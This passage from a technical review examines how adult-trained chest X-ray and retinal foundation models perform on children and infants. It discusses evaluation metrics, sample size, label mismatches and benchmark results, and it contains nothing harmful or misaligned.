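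Only the formula for average precision includes prevalence. It also divides by the share of patients who score above the threshold, which gives more weight to mistakes among high scores. High scores are more common in groups with more disease, so a developer who uses average precision to choose between models may favour those groups.

McDermott and colleagues tested this on two simulated groups with disease prevalences of 5% and 1%. At each step, they shuffled the scores slightly in 15 random ways and kept the best version. The AUROC of the lower-prevalence group fell when they chose the best version by AUPRC, but both groups improved when they chose it by AUROC. Results on real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, and closer to the prediction where prevalence differed more.

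Precision still matters because doctors use it to judge how far to trust a positive result. But comparing it fairly between adults and children requires the same prevalence in both groups, which researchers can achieve by reweighting the patients.

### Sample size

The uncertainty in sensitivity depends on the number of diseased patients, not on the size of the whole collection. A thousand children's X-rays include only 30 diseased children if the prevalence is 3%. For an observed sensitivity p among n diseased children, the Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval of

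[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a model finds 24 of 30 diseased children, its sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 62.7% to 90.5%. If it finds 240 of 300, its sensitivity is still 80%, but the interval narrows to 75.1% to 84.1%.

A gap is harder to measure than a single rate because both groups add uncertainty. If a model finds 270 of 300 diseased adults (a sensitivity of 90%) and 80% of diseased children, the observed gap is 10 percentage points. Combining the two Wilson intervals gives a range of −1 to 28 points with 30 diseased children, and 4 to 16 points with 300. The smaller study's result is compatible with both equal performance and a very large gap, so "no significant difference" would be a misleading summary.

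Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) say in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that many studies testing models on new patients are too small. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the disease and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration plot, but they consider this only a starting point. For a model that predicts which Covid patients will deteriorate, they calculated that estimating AUROC to within about 0.05 either way would take 347 patients. If adults and children each had that margin, the margin on the transfer gap would be about 0.07. Checking the same model's calibration properly would take 949 patients, including 408 who deteriorated.

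One simulation generated 100 studies of 100 patients each, using a perfectly calibrated model. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0 to 30% across the studies. A small test on children could therefore easily give the wrong answer about whether a model is dangerous.

Published margins of error do not always measure this uncertainty. The "±" figures that Inácio and colleagues report show how much results varied when they trained each model three times from different random starting points. All three versions were tested on the same children, so the figures don't show how results would change with other children. Bootstrapping can estimate that by repeatedly drawing a new sample from the test patients, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result each time. If some patients have several images, it should draw patients rather than images, because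 two X-rays of one child provide less information than X-rays of two children.

An average over several diseases can hide how few cases some of them have. Inácio and colleagues' main measure is the unweighted average of the AUROCs for five labels, so a label with a handful of positive children counts as much as a common one. If chance moves that label's AUROC by 0.10, the average moves by 0.02. Inácio and colleagues warn that their averages are less reliable because few children have some of the findings.

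### Age bands

Results for all patients combined reveal little about a small group. If children made up 1% of the invented patients, the classifier's overall AUROC would be 0.96 and its false-positive rate 11%, the same as for adults alone after rounding. *One Size Fits None* (2025) reports that overall measures often hid differences between patients in subgroup tests on three clinical tasks.

If half the invented patients were children, the overall AUROC would be 0.91, which is lower than the AUROC for either group alone. Some healthy children have higher scores than some diseased adults, and those pairs count as mistakes even though a doctor would never compare the two patients. An AUROC for "children" that combines newborns with teenagers has the same problem.

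Children need to be divided into several age bands. Radiologists suspect an enlarged heart when the cardiothoracic ratio (the heart's width divided by the chest's) is above 0.60 in newborns, 0.55 in infants and 0.50 in older children, so no single threshold suits everyone under 18. Pooling all children can also hide the worst results. If 100 infants had a false-positive rate of 69% and 900 older children had a rate of 11%, the rate for all 1,000 would be 17%.

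Narrower age bands include fewer patients, and each band needs enough patients with and without the disease. Five age bands and five diseases make 25 comparisons, so even if age had no effect, about one would probably appear significant at the usual 5% level. Researchers can limit these false positives by choosing the bands before they see the results and correcting for the number of tests. They can also fit a smooth curve of error rate against age, which uses data from all the children and avoids arbitrary cut-offs.

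### Making labels match

Adults' and children's images often come from different datasets with different lists of diagnoses. Before comparing results, researchers have to harmonise the labels by merging or dropping diagnoses until the lists match. Inácio and colleagues used five labels for adults and children in Vietnam: pneumonia, tuberculosis, lung tumour, other diseases and no finding.

Labels with the same name may mean different things. "Other diseases" covers whatever a dataset's own list leaves out, and the adult list has six labels while the children's has 15. If children whose only diagnosis was one of the excluded labels stay in the test, they count as negative for all five labels, including "no finding", so they are recorded as neither sick nor healthy.

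Radiologists also labelled the adult and child images differently. Three radiologists independently read each adult training image, and Inácio and colleagues counted a disease as present if any of the three reported it. Only one radiologist read each child's image. Suppose that every radiologist misses 20% of cases and wrongly reports disease in 5% of healthy patients. If their errors were independent, three readers together would miss under 1% of cases but wrongly label 14% of healthy patients as having the disease. Radiologists tend to struggle with the same images, so the true difference between one reader and three is probably smaller, but the model would still be trained on one definition of disease and tested on another.

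Wrong labels can create a transfer gap by themselves. If 20% of the invented children labelled as diseased were actually healthy, and the errors were random, the classifier's measured AUROC in children would fall from 0.96 to 0.87, even though the classifier was no worse.

### Other differences between hospitals

Differences in imaging technique can be mistaken for an effect of age. The heart appears larger when a patient lies down or when the X-rays pass from front to back, and hospitals image small children in these ways more often. If a second hospital's technique added 0.03 to every invented adult's cardiothoracic ratio, the false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.50 would rise from 11% to 31% with no children involved. Even with good technique, the ratio is an imperfect guide to heart size. Simkus, Gutierrez Gimeno and colleagues doubted that a universal cut-off of 0.50 was a good indicator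 of an enlarged heart, so they compared X-rays with heart MRI scans in 309 patients (*Limitations of cardiothoracic ratio derived from chest radiographs*, 2021).

The severity of disease in each group also affects AUROC. A specialist hospital may see advanced cases, while a general hospital sees mild ones that are harder to detect. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) points out that the severity and appearance of a disease can differ between groups with the same diagnosis. If the children in the invented example had milder disease and an average score of 0.58 instead of 0.62, their AUROC would be 0.86, the same as for a group of adults with equally mild disease.

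Some tasks may be harder in one group no matter how much data a developer collects. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) describes a model trained only on women that was still worse at finding some chest conditions in women than in men. The paper also mentions label errors and differences in image quality as possible causes of gaps between the sexes.

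Researchers can estimate how much of a gap comes from adapting a model on adults by comparing it with a model adapted on children, testing both on the same children. If the first model has an AUROC of 0.92 in adults and 0.80 in children, the transfer gap is 0.12. If the second reaches 0.82 in those children, training on children has recovered only 0.02 of that gap. The remaining 0.10 may be due to harder cases or poor labels. But the second model may also have had too few images to learn from, in which case training on more children might narrow the gap further.

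### How well each design isolates age

The table lists four study designs, from the weakest to the strongest at separating age from other causes.

| Design | What stays the same | What else could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Adults and children from two datasets | The model and the names of the labels | Hospital, equipment, annotators, disease mix |
| Adults and children from one hospital | The hospital and usually its record system | Separate wards, equipment and specialists; disease mix |
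| Matched adults and children | Recorded details such as sex, diagnosis and imaging technique | Anything the hospital did not record |
| Changed pretraining data | The test images, their labels and the adaptation method | Random variation between training runs; other changes in the data |

Comparing two datasets can show that a model performs badly on a particular set of children, which is useful to a hospital that sees similar children, but it can't show that age is the reason. Testing the model on adults from a third hospital helps show how much of the drop could come from the change of hospital. For example, a 0.12 drop in AUROC in children from another hospital would not be strong evidence of an age effect, because the AUROC of RETFound's stroke predictor fell by more than that between two groups of adults.

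Using data from one hospital removes many of these differences, but not all. Children may have their own ward, portable X-ray machine and specialist radiologist. They may also come to the hospital for different reasons than adults.

Matching accounts for differences that the hospital recorded. None of this section's sources uses it to compare adults and children, but Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, used a similar method to compare sexes and racial groups. They resampled 38,240 test X-rays from a single collection to balance the groups for race, age and disease prevalence. For each model, they set one threshold that gave an overall false-positive rate of 20%, so that they could see whether any group's rate differed. They used 2,000 bootstrap samples to estimate the uncertainty.

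Matching is harder across ages. A researcher can match a child with pneumonia to an adult with pneumonia of similar severity, but a newborn's lung disease has no adult equivalent. The children who can be matched may therefore be unusual, so results for them may not apply to most children. Resampling also can't add information. If a collection has 20 children with a disease, drawing them repeatedly to make a group of 1,000 still tests the model on only 20 children.

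All three of these designs ask whether a model performs differently by age. To find out whether the shortage of children in pretraining is the cause, researchers have to change the pretraining data. They train two encoders with the same method and the same number of images, but with different shares of children. They then adapt both in the same way and test them on the same children:

effect of pretraining composition = AUROC with more children − AUROC with fewer children

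Because both encoders are tested on the same images and labels, a difficult disease mix or a poor camera cannot by itself explain a difference between them. The total number of pretraining images has to stay the same, or any benefit might come from more data rather than more children's images. The added children's images should also resemble the adults' in other respects, since images from a new hospital would change the range of cameras as well as ages. Ruling out chance requires repeated training runs, which take a lot of computing time. At two weeks per run, as for RETFound, three runs for each of two mixtures would take 12 weeks.

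## Adult-trained chest X-ray models tested on children

The October 2026 benchmark by Inácio and colleagues is the most direct test of foundation models on children's chest X-rays. They adapted eight networks to the same diagnostic task using only adults' X-rays, then tested them on adults and children. Every network did worse on the children, with drops in AUROC ranging from 0.10 to 0.41.

### Design of the benchmark

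The adults' X-rays came from VinDr-CXR and the children's from PediCXR, both Vietnamese collections. Inácio and colleagues used the ages stored in the image files to remove children from the adult training set, which left 11,894 X-rays for training and 2,974 for validation. Most VinDr-CXR files have no recorded age, so a few children may remain. The official test sets contain 3,000 adults' X-rays and 1,397 children's.

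The eight networks differ mainly in their pretraining. DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 are conventional networks that learned to label everyday photographs. The other six are foundation models. CLIP learned by matching everyday pictures to captions, and DINOv2 learned from everyday pictures without any text. BiomedCLIP, MedCLIP and BioViL-T learned from medical images and text, and RAD-DINO from chest X-rays alone. Inácio and colleagues kept only each model's image encoder and attached the same kind of classifier to it, so their results don't cover zero-shot use with typed diagnoses.

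They adapted each network by linear probing, partial fine-tuning and full fine-tuning, and ran each method three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 training runs. Each run made 100 passes through the adult images, and they kept the version with the highest AUROC on the adult validation set. They did not use PediCXR images to adapt the networks or to choose which version to keep.

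### Results

The table shows AUROC averaged over the five labels and the three runs. The gaps come from unrounded figures.

| Model | Pretraining data | Adults, linear probing | Children, linear probing | Transfer gap, linear probing | Children, partial fine-tuning | Children, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | Medical images and text | 0.920 | 0.793 | 0.127 | 0.768 | 0.765 |
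| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays | 0.923 | 0.792 | 0.131 | 0.798 | 0.788 |
| BiomedCLIP | Scientific figures and captions | 0.854 | 0.750 | 0.105 | 0.743 | 0.718 |
| DINOv2 | Everyday pictures | 0.834 | 0.572 | 0.262 | 0.734 | 0.711 |
| DenseNet-121 | Labelled everyday photographs | 0.776 | 0.561 | 0.215 | 0.631 | 0.664 |
| CLIP | Everyday pictures and captions | 0.732 | 0.530 | 0.203 | 0.507 | 0.685 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Labelled everyday photographs | 0.744 | 0.468 | 0.276 | 0.504 | 0.508 |
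| BioViL-T | Chest X-rays and reports | 0.807 | 0.392 | 0.414 | 0.583 | 0.682 |

With linear probing, RAD-DINO's AUROC was 0.923 in adults and 0.792 in children, which means it ranked a negative case above a positive one in about 8% of adult pairs and 21% of child pairs. BiomedCLIP had the smallest gap between adults and children of all the models, at 0.105, but its AUROC in children was 0.04 lower than RAD-DINO's. Its gap was small because it was also weaker on adults.

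MedCLIP and RAD-DINO had equal AUROCs in children, but MedCLIP's average precision was 0.35 and RAD-DINO's was 0.25. In adults, both models had an average precision of 0.64. Both were tested on the same children, so differences in disease prevalence can't explain the gap in children. The children who received MedCLIP's highest scores had the condition more often than those who received RAD-DINO's highest scores.

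BioViL-T's AUROC of 0.392 in children is worse than guessing. Averaged over the labels, it ranked children without a condition above children with it more often than not. The three training runs gave almost identical results (standard deviation 0.001), so an unlucky run doesn't explain the score. This can happen when a classifier relies on a cue whose link to illness is reversed in the new group. For example, a classifier that had learned to treat a wide central shadow as a sign of illness could rank healthy toddlers as the sickest children. The benchmark does not show whether BioViL-T used a cue like this. Inácio and colleagues note that BioViL-T is the only one of the six foundation models with a convolutional encoder (ResNet-50) rather than a transformer. Its pretraining also differed from the others', and they can't tell which difference mattered.

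BioViL-T's failure shows that pretraining on chest X-rays does not guarantee good results in children, but a comparison of DINOv2 and RAD-DINO suggests that it can help a lot. RAD-DINO is DINOv2 with further training on chest X-rays, and the two encoders have the same architecture and number of weights. With linear probing, RAD-DINO's AUROC in children was 0.22 higher than DINOv2's, and its gap was half as large. Most of the extra X-rays were probably of adults, so adult images seem to have made the features much more useful for children in this case. Inácio and colleagues consider this one of their better-controlled comparisons, though they warn that the models' training methods also differed.

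Some of the five conditions are rare in the children's test set, so the averages are not precise to three decimal places. If only ten children had one of the conditions, chance could easily move a model's average by about 0.03 in either direction. That is too little to explain a gap of 0.13, but it could change the ranking of models that differ by a few hundredths.

### When fine-tuning on adults helps children

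Averaged over the eight networks, AUROC in children rose from 0.61 with linear probing to 0.66 with partial fine-tuning and 0.69 with full fine-tuning. BioViL-T alone accounts for more than two-fifths of the total rise, and three networks did not improve, so the averages may not mean that deeper adaptation on images of adults is generally better.

Full fine-tuning raised the AUROC in children for all five networks that scored below 0.6 under linear probing. It slightly lowered it for the three that started at about 0.75 or above, although RAD-DINO's decline of 0.004 is small enough to be due to chance.

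Fine-tuning on adults probably helps in children because the two groups share much of their anatomy and disease. An encoder trained only on everyday pictures may not represent a hazy patch of lung in a form that a linear classifier can use. Fine-tuning on adult X-rays can correct this, and much of what the encoder learns will also apply to a child's lung. DINOv2 gained 0.16 in children when fine-tuning changed only its last block and classifier, then lost a little of that gain when fine-tuning changed the whole encoder.

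Before fine-tuning, MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP had features that worked fairly well for children. Fine-tuning favors any change that helps separate sick adults from healthy ones in VinDr-CXR, even if it discards information useful only in children. This fits Kumar and colleagues' theory of feature distortion. The benchmark did not include their remedy, which is training the classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole network.

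Switching from linear probing to full fine-tuning raised BiomedCLIP's AUROC by 0.006 in adults but lowered it by 0.032 in children. The same switch raised MedCLIP's AUROC by 0.004 in adults and lowered it by 0.028 in children. A developer who compared the two methods only on adults would have chosen the one that was worse for children.

This pattern needs some caution because the networks differed in more than the depth of adaptation. Inácio and colleagues updated convolutional encoders with a learning rate ten times that of the transformers, which makes each step's changes larger. "Partial" fine-tuning also changed about 8% of RAD-DINO's weights but 57% of BioViL-T's. Some of BioViL-T's large improvement could come from these settings rather than from its weak starting point.

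### Why adult scores don't predict the gap

Models that do well on adults tend to do well on children, but there are large exceptions. With linear probing, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP had similar scores in adults (0.834 and 0.854), but BiomedCLIP led by 0.18 in children. BioViL-T scored 0.07 higher than CLIP in adults but 0.14 lower in children.

Two models can get the same score on adult chest X-rays while relying on different cues, and the adult results would not distinguish them. One might rely mostly on cloudy areas in the lung, which are a sign of pneumonia at any age, while the other relies heavily on the width of the central shadow, which normally varies with age.

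The clearest evidence comes from the three fully fine-tuned copies of DenseNet-121, which had the same training images and starting encoder weights and differed only in their random seeds. Their AUROCs were almost the same in adults, with a standard deviation of 0.005, but in children the standard deviation was 0.079, about 15 times as large. Choosing the copy with the best adult score would have been close to choosing one at random for children.

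### Enlarged hearts in healthy children

The benchmark's five labels don't include an enlarged heart, which is where the difference between adult and child anatomy is easiest to predict. Erdman and colleagues tested this directly. They trained classifiers to detect cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in adults and counted how often these classifiers reported it in healthy children:

1. They trained four copies of ConvNeXt-B, a conventional image classifier with 89 million weights. Each copy learned from a different adult-majority collection: VinDr-CXR, ChestX-ray14, PadChest or CheXpert.
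2. For each copy, they set the operating threshold on a separate calibration set from the adult data, using the Youden index.
3. They ran each copy on healthy adults it had not seen and on healthy children from PediCXR, none older than ten, and calculated false-positive rates by age.

In healthy adults, the classifiers showed no consistent age bias across the four collections. In children, the false-positive rate rose as age fell, regardless of which collection the classifier was trained on. Lu, Hua and Erdman report an error rate as high as 50% for healthy children under two in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data points to growing age*, a summary on Microsoft's research blog.

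In the preprint, Erdman and colleagues put the four classifiers' false-positive rates on a common scale and found a correlation of −0.93 with age. Because of this scaling, the correlation measures how steadily the rates fall with age, not how high they are. It also describes average rates for age groups, and individual children of the same age may have very different scores.

Children's X-rays often have different contrast from adults', partly because hospitals use lower doses of radiation. To test whether this caused the errors, the team used histogram matching, which adjusts the brightness values in one image so that their distribution matches that of another. The high error rates in young children remained. Histogram matching doesn't change the size of the heart or chest, so this result would be expected if proportions were the problem. AuntMinnie reports that the pattern also persisted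 after contrast adjustment in the version published in 2026.

Comparing younger and older children from the same hospital gives better evidence of an effect of age than comparing adults in one collection with children in another. A difference between hospitals can't explain why two-year-olds had more false positives than nine-year-olds. Other factors that vary with age still could, such as positioning or how deeply a child breathes in.

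The classifiers in this test were not foundation models. But a better encoder might not prevent the error, because a classifier trained on adult X-rays could still label an infant's normal heart as enlarged.

Models can also miss disease. Muringathuparambil and colleagues gave the medical model MedGemma an X-ray of an infant with a large amount of fluid around the heart. The heart's outline was round and greatly enlarged, but MedGemma described its size as normal. In a child with confirmed tuberculosis, it reported a cloudy area in the upper left lung but did not suggest the disease. It also failed to identify tuberculosis in an adult with classic signs, so that error may have little to do with age. These are single cases, so they can't show how common such failures are.

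### Earlier pneumonia studies

Researchers were testing adult-trained networks on children before foundation models became common, and some found the results encouraging. Rollan-Martinez-Herrera, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *CNNs trained with adult data are useful in pediatrics*, trained a conventional network to tell pneumonia from healthy lungs. They selected 46,947 X-rays from three public adult collections and removed those with poor positioning or with several tubes or wires over the lungs. Five trained readers reviewed the pneumonia labels. The team also used software to mask everything outside the chest so the network could not use irrelevant background details.

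A chest X-ray network trained on adults had an AUROC of 0.95 in adults and 0.82 on 5,856 X-rays of children aged one to five from a hospital in Guangzhou, China. Rollan-Martinez-Herrera and colleagues argue that this is good enough to change how researchers use scarce children's images. They suggest training on plentiful adult data and saving the children's images for testing, which takes far fewer images than training.

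Networks trained on the Guangzhou children have scored AUROCs above 0.9, but the paper reasonably objects that they were tested on images from the same hospital they learned from, which probably inflates their scores. Even so, the adult-trained network's AUROC of 0.82 does not obviously make it useful. Its yes-or-no answers were right for 75% of the children, and since 73% of the children had pneumonia, answering "pneumonia" every time would have been right almost as often. The AUROC shows that the network's scores did help separate children with pneumonia from those without it, so a threshold chosen for children might have produced better answers.

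A year earlier, George Morcos of the University of Maryland and his colleagues had used the same Guangzhou X-rays to test an existing open-source model. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was trained on seven public collections in which children made up less than 5% of the images. It found 80% of the pneumonia cases and wrongly reported pneumonia in 32% of the healthy children. Morton's *Can adult-based AI models apply to pediatric chest x-ray imaging?* quotes the team calling adult-trained algorithms "a great starting point" for children's imaging. The team recommended using adult models to speed up paediatric research rather than putting them straight into clinics.

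Laborie and colleagues give this model's AUROC as 0.74, but that figure is probably too low. It matches the average of the model's sensitivity (79.8%) and specificity (67.7%), which is what you get if you calculate AUROC from yes-or-no answers instead of the underlying scores. That calculation ignores how the model ranked X-rays that got the same answer. The 0.74 therefore doesn't show that this model was worse than the one with 0.82.

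Morcos and colleagues also concluded that the model did worse on viral pneumonia than on bacterial pneumonia, but their counts don't support this. They tested each type together with the same 1,583 healthy children, about 512 of whom were false positives. The model gave 2,734 positive results in the bacterial comparison and 1,701 in the viral one. Subtracting the false positives shows that it found 2,222 of 2,780 bacterial cases and 1,189 of 1,493 viral cases, or 80% of each. Precision was lower for viral pneumonia only because there were fewer viral cases and the same number of false positives.

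### Commercial software and infants

Tests of commercial software suggest that much of the problem is with children aged two or younger. A team led by Hyun Joo Shin tested Lunit Insight, a product for adult chest X-rays, on 2,273 X-rays of patients under 18 at two hospitals in South Korea. Laborie and colleagues report that its accuracy was 87.5%, compared with the vendor's figure of 97–99% for adults. Children aged two or younger accounted for 81.5% of the errors.

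Accuracy rose to 96.9% when the team left out these youngest children and, according to Laborie and colleagues, cardiomegaly. AuntMinnie's *AI chest x-ray software looks promising for use in children* mentions only the first exclusion. The software could have performed well on lungs at that age but misjudged hearts, and the 96.9% figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each exclusion.

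Shin, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing adult-oriented artificial intelligence for pediatric chest radiographs by adjusting operating points*, then examined whether the thresholds were the problem. In a larger group of children, the software's AUROC was between 0.973 and 0.996 for four findings, far higher than any model achieved in the benchmark by Inácio and colleagues. The two tests covered different diagnoses and age groups, so they are not directly comparable, but the result shows that adult-oriented software can rank children's X-rays very well.

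Although the software's AUROC for all children combined was excellent, at its standard threshold it missed half the cases of pneumothorax (air trapped outside the lung) in infants. Lowering the threshold from 15% to 11% raised sensitivity only from 0.5 to 0.6. With ten cases, that would be one more child detected.

Laborie and colleagues also describe an older program that outlines the lungs by fitting them to adult examples. Its Dice score, which runs from 0 (no overlap with an expert's outline) to 1 (a perfect match), was 0.95 in adults, 0.94 in patients aged 11 to 17, 0.83 in those aged 2 to 10 and 0.37 in children under two. There were only 161 children's X-rays, 52 of them from the youngest group, but chance is very unlikely to explain so large a fall. The program works quite differently from a neural network, so infants are difficult for methods other than deep learning too.

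### What the wider reviews found

At the 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, Rachel Ivy of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital presented a systematic review of adult-trained models tested on children. Carey (2025) reports in *How are adult-trained radiology AI models faring in pediatrics?* that only 15 of the more than 2,000 articles Ivy's team found met their criteria. Just two models performed about as well on children as on adults, and both outlined organs on CT scans. The others did modestly to substantially worse on children.

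Laborie and colleagues included 20 studies and came to a similar conclusion. All but two of the studies found worse performance in children. The two reviews cover much of the same material, so they don't independently confirm each other. Laborie and colleagues note that several of the 20 studies reused the same patients, which leaves 16 separate groups of children.

Despite the CT results, organ-outlining software may not be safe at every age. One study found no significant difference between adults and children, but it tested only organs in the head and neck and included only 26 children. Few of them were infants, so the study is weak evidence that the software works for infants. In another study, models trained on adults had Dice scores of 0.80 to 0.92 for organs in adults and 0.07 to 0.65 in children aged two and under.

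Some of the reported drops may also have little to do with training data. A lung-nodule detector found 95.5% of nodules in adults' CT scans and 53.1% in children's, but the children's nodules were smaller, averaging 5.4 mm across compared with 11.0 mm in adults. Small nodules are harder to find at any age, so a fair comparison would need adults with nodules the same size as the children's.

### Age, hospital and training data

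These tests can show a hospital that it shouldn't rely on a model for infants, but they show much less about why the models fail.

A model can perform worse just because it is used at a different hospital. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI Across Multinational Public and Private*, tested ten chest X-ray models, including BioViL-T, on seven public collections and on five hospital collections that the models had never seen. They set thresholds to catch 95% of cases, then measured specificity, the share of patients without a finding whom the model correctly cleared. On the hospital collections, specificity was 13 percentage points lower for MAVL, one of the two best models, and 15 points lower for a DenseNet. These figures can't be subtracted from the AUROC gaps that Inácio and colleagues found, but they make it likely that some of each gap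 comes from the change of hospital.

The heart test and the commercial software tests are stronger evidence that age itself matters, because in both, errors were concentrated among the youngest children within the same group of hospitals. Anatomy also gives good reason to expect an age effect for hearts. The effect is less certain for pneumonia, tuberculosis and the benchmark's other labels. Reporting the PediCXR results by age, which Inácio and colleagues did not do, would be a simple way to find out whether the gap is larger for infants than for ten-year-olds.

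By design, the benchmark also did not use PediCXR's 7,728 training images. Adapting the same models on those images would help show how much of each gap comes from adapting them only on adults.

None of these tests varied the number of children in the pretraining data, so they can't show that a shortage of children caused the gaps. RAD-DINO did much better than DINOv2 in children after extra training on X-rays that were probably mostly of adults, which is a reason not to assume that the shortage was the cause. Replacing some of those adult X-rays with children's might have improved the results further, or it might have made little difference once the classifier had learned from labelled X-rays of children.

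## Adult-pretrained retinal models tested on infants and children

Retinopathy of prematurity (ROP) is a hard test for a retinal model trained on adults, because it affects only the developing eyes of babies born early. In *Using an adult retinal image analysis foundation model for retinopathy of prematurity staging*, Mahboob, Ahsan and Wilms (2025) fine-tuned RETFound to grade ROP severity on the largest public collection of ROP images. Although RETFound had been pretrained on almost a million fundus photographs of adults, it was no more accurate than general-purpose image classifiers pretrained on the everyday photographs in ImageNet.

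Mahboob and colleagues call this surprising. Labelled images of children are scarce, so pretraining on adult retinas should help. RETFound's training also started from ImageNet weights, so the comparison roughly tests what adult retinal images add to everyday ones. They seem to have added little or nothing for grading ROP. The experiment doesn't show whether pretraining on newborns' images would have worked better.

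### Why newborns are a severe test

Doctors grade ROP from stage 1 to stage 5. *Automated Quantification of Retinopathy of Prematurity Stage via Ultrawidefield OCT* (Burt, Coyner and colleagues) explains that the stage depends on the appearance of the border where the retina's blood vessels end. Healthy adult retinas don't have this border.

*Automated Explainable Multidimensional Deep Learning Platform of Retinal Images* calls the widened, twisting vessels of ROP "plus disease". These vessels may differ less from the adult images used to train an encoder, because adults can have twisted vessels for other reasons.

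The camera differs too. *An Interpretable System for Screening the Severity Level of Retinopathy* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), for example, used 6,100 images from a RetCam, a wide-field handheld camera common in newborn screening. Age, disease and camera all change at once, so we can't tell which one caused a poor result in newborns.

### RETFound's advantage in adults

The ROP result may have less to do with age than it seems, because RETFound often has no advantage in adults either. In *Are Traditional Deep Learning Model Approaches as Effective as a Retinal-Specific Foundation Model* (2025), RETFound and conventional networks detected eye diseases about equally well after fine-tuning on full datasets. One test group was Indian adults aged 30 to 100.

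RETFound outperformed ResNet50, an older conventional network, when labelled images were scarce, but only for some diseases. With 400 images or fewer, RETFound's AUROC for glaucoma ranged from 0.738 to 0.990 across the tests, compared with 0.613 to 0.868 for ResNet50. SwinV2, a newer general-purpose network, did about as well as RETFound on this task. RETFound also beat ResNet50 at detecting diabetic retinopathy with 500 images or fewer, but had no clear advantage for cataracts even with small datasets.

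A more informative test on newborns would therefore vary the number of labelled images. If RETFound beat an ImageNet model with 100 images but not with several thousand, adult pretraining would still be useful to a hospital with few labels. If RETFound had no advantage with any number of images, its features probably contain little that is useful for ROP.

### Tests with an unchanged encoder

Fine-tuning can hide differences between encoders because it rewrites them. Linear probing leaves them unchanged, so it is a more direct test of what pretraining has taught a model. Engelmann and Bernabeu (2025), in *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model*, used it to compare three retinal models on images of premature babies from China. They describe the pretraining data of all three as adult-only:

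- RETFound, with 904,170 images.
- DERETFound, with 150,786 real images from four public collections and more than a million synthetic ones.
- RETFound-Green, their own model, with 75,000 public images.

Engelmann and Bernabeu's 2024 preprint gives the most detail on the newborns. All three models had AUROCs above 0.99 for distinguishing healthy retinas, retinas with ROP and retinas with scars from laser treatment. Grading the stage of ROP was harder, and there RETFound-Green did best, DERETFound was somewhat behind, and the original RETFound was substantially worse.

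Features learned from adults can be very useful for at least some tasks in newborns. Laser scars may be an easy case, because doctors also use lasers to treat diabetic eye disease, and RETFound's training images, mostly of people with diabetes, probably include many treated eyes. Adult-trained encoders may do worse on staging because they lack features for the border where vessels end, but staging is also harder for models trained on babies. One such model, DeepROP, was 96% accurate at identifying ROP in a clinical setting but only 76% accurate at separating minor from severe cases, according to the review *Deep Learning Algorithms for the Diagnosis and Staging of Retinopathy of Prematurity*.

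RETFound-Green started as DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder, and was then trained on adult retinal images. It did better than DINOv2 on six of the nine newborn tasks and worse on three. When both models used smaller images of 224 × 224 pixels, it did better on seven and worse on two. Training on adult retinal images therefore seems to have helped somewhat, which is more encouraging than the result for the original RETFound.

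These counts of wins exaggerate how certain the ranking is. Engelmann and Bernabeu drew 100 bootstrap samples from the test images, calculated each model's AUROC on every sample, and applied a significance test to the 100 pairs of results. But all the samples come from the same babies, so drawing more samples makes smaller differences "significant" without adding evidence. With 100 samples, an advantage of about a fifth of a standard error can count as a win, while a conventional test would require about two standard errors.

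The original RETFound had six times as many real images as DERETFound, so a lack of images doesn't easily explain its weakness at staging. The two models have the same architecture and were both trained to reconstruct hidden patches of images. DERETFound's images came from more varied sources, including a glaucoma screening collection, which may have helped it with an unfamiliar group. Its synthetic images could also explain the difference.

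RETFound-Green's training method may also help explain its success. It uses two copies of DINOv2. The first stays fixed and receives a clean retinal image. The second receives the same image with noise added and up to a third of its patches removed, and is trained to match the first copy's features. Engelmann and Bernabeu designed this method to teach the model about retinas without making it forget useful general features. They also argue that rebuilding pixels is a poor way to learn small details. If a hidden patch might contain a tiny lesion in any of several places, the guess with the lowest average error is a blur, so training does little to make the encoder represent lesions. The same argument could apply to the thin line that marks early ROP.

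The features also seem to reflect something other than disease. When Engelmann and Bernabeu reduced each image's features to two dimensions, the newborns' images formed three clusters that did not match ROP status. The images came from three camera systems, which could explain the clusters, but the researchers did not check this.

### A larger newborn collection

In *SABPI-Net*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested RETFound on far more babies. They collected 174,540 images from 13,314 patients at Shenzhen Eye Hospital and sorted them into five groups: normal, ROP at any stage, aggressive ROP, laser-treated ROP and other infant eye diseases. They used about 70% of the patients' images for training. They also ran the same networks on OIA-ODIR, a public collection of mostly adult fundus photographs.

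| Model | Accuracy, newborns | AUROC, newborns | Accuracy, OIA-ODIR | AUROC, OIA-ODIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABPI-Net | 95.3% | 0.992 | 63.6% | 0.887 |
| Swin-S | 93.1% | 0.982 | 60.6% | 0.852 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 92.8% | 0.981 | 55.3% | 0.817 |
| FIT-Net | 92.6% | 0.976 | 60.1% | 0.848 |
| RETFound | 92.3% | 0.977 | 61.4% | 0.860 |
| Conformer-S | 92.0% | 0.974 | 58.1% | 0.841 |
| ViT-B | 91.2% | 0.973 | 58.8% | 0.859 |
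| ResNet50 | 91.0% | 0.969 | 58.5% | 0.819 |

Of the seven existing models, RETFound was the most accurate on OIA-ODIR but only fourth on newborns. This is weak evidence that adult pretraining helps less with babies. The newborn test set contains roughly 17,000 images from 1,300 babies. The margin of error on RETFound's accuracy is between 0.4 and 1.4 percentage points, depending on how alike each baby's images are, and Swin-S beat RETFound by only 0.8 points. The paper also doesn't state how the other networks were pretrained. And with about 120,000 labelled images for training, any advantage from pretraining would probably be small.

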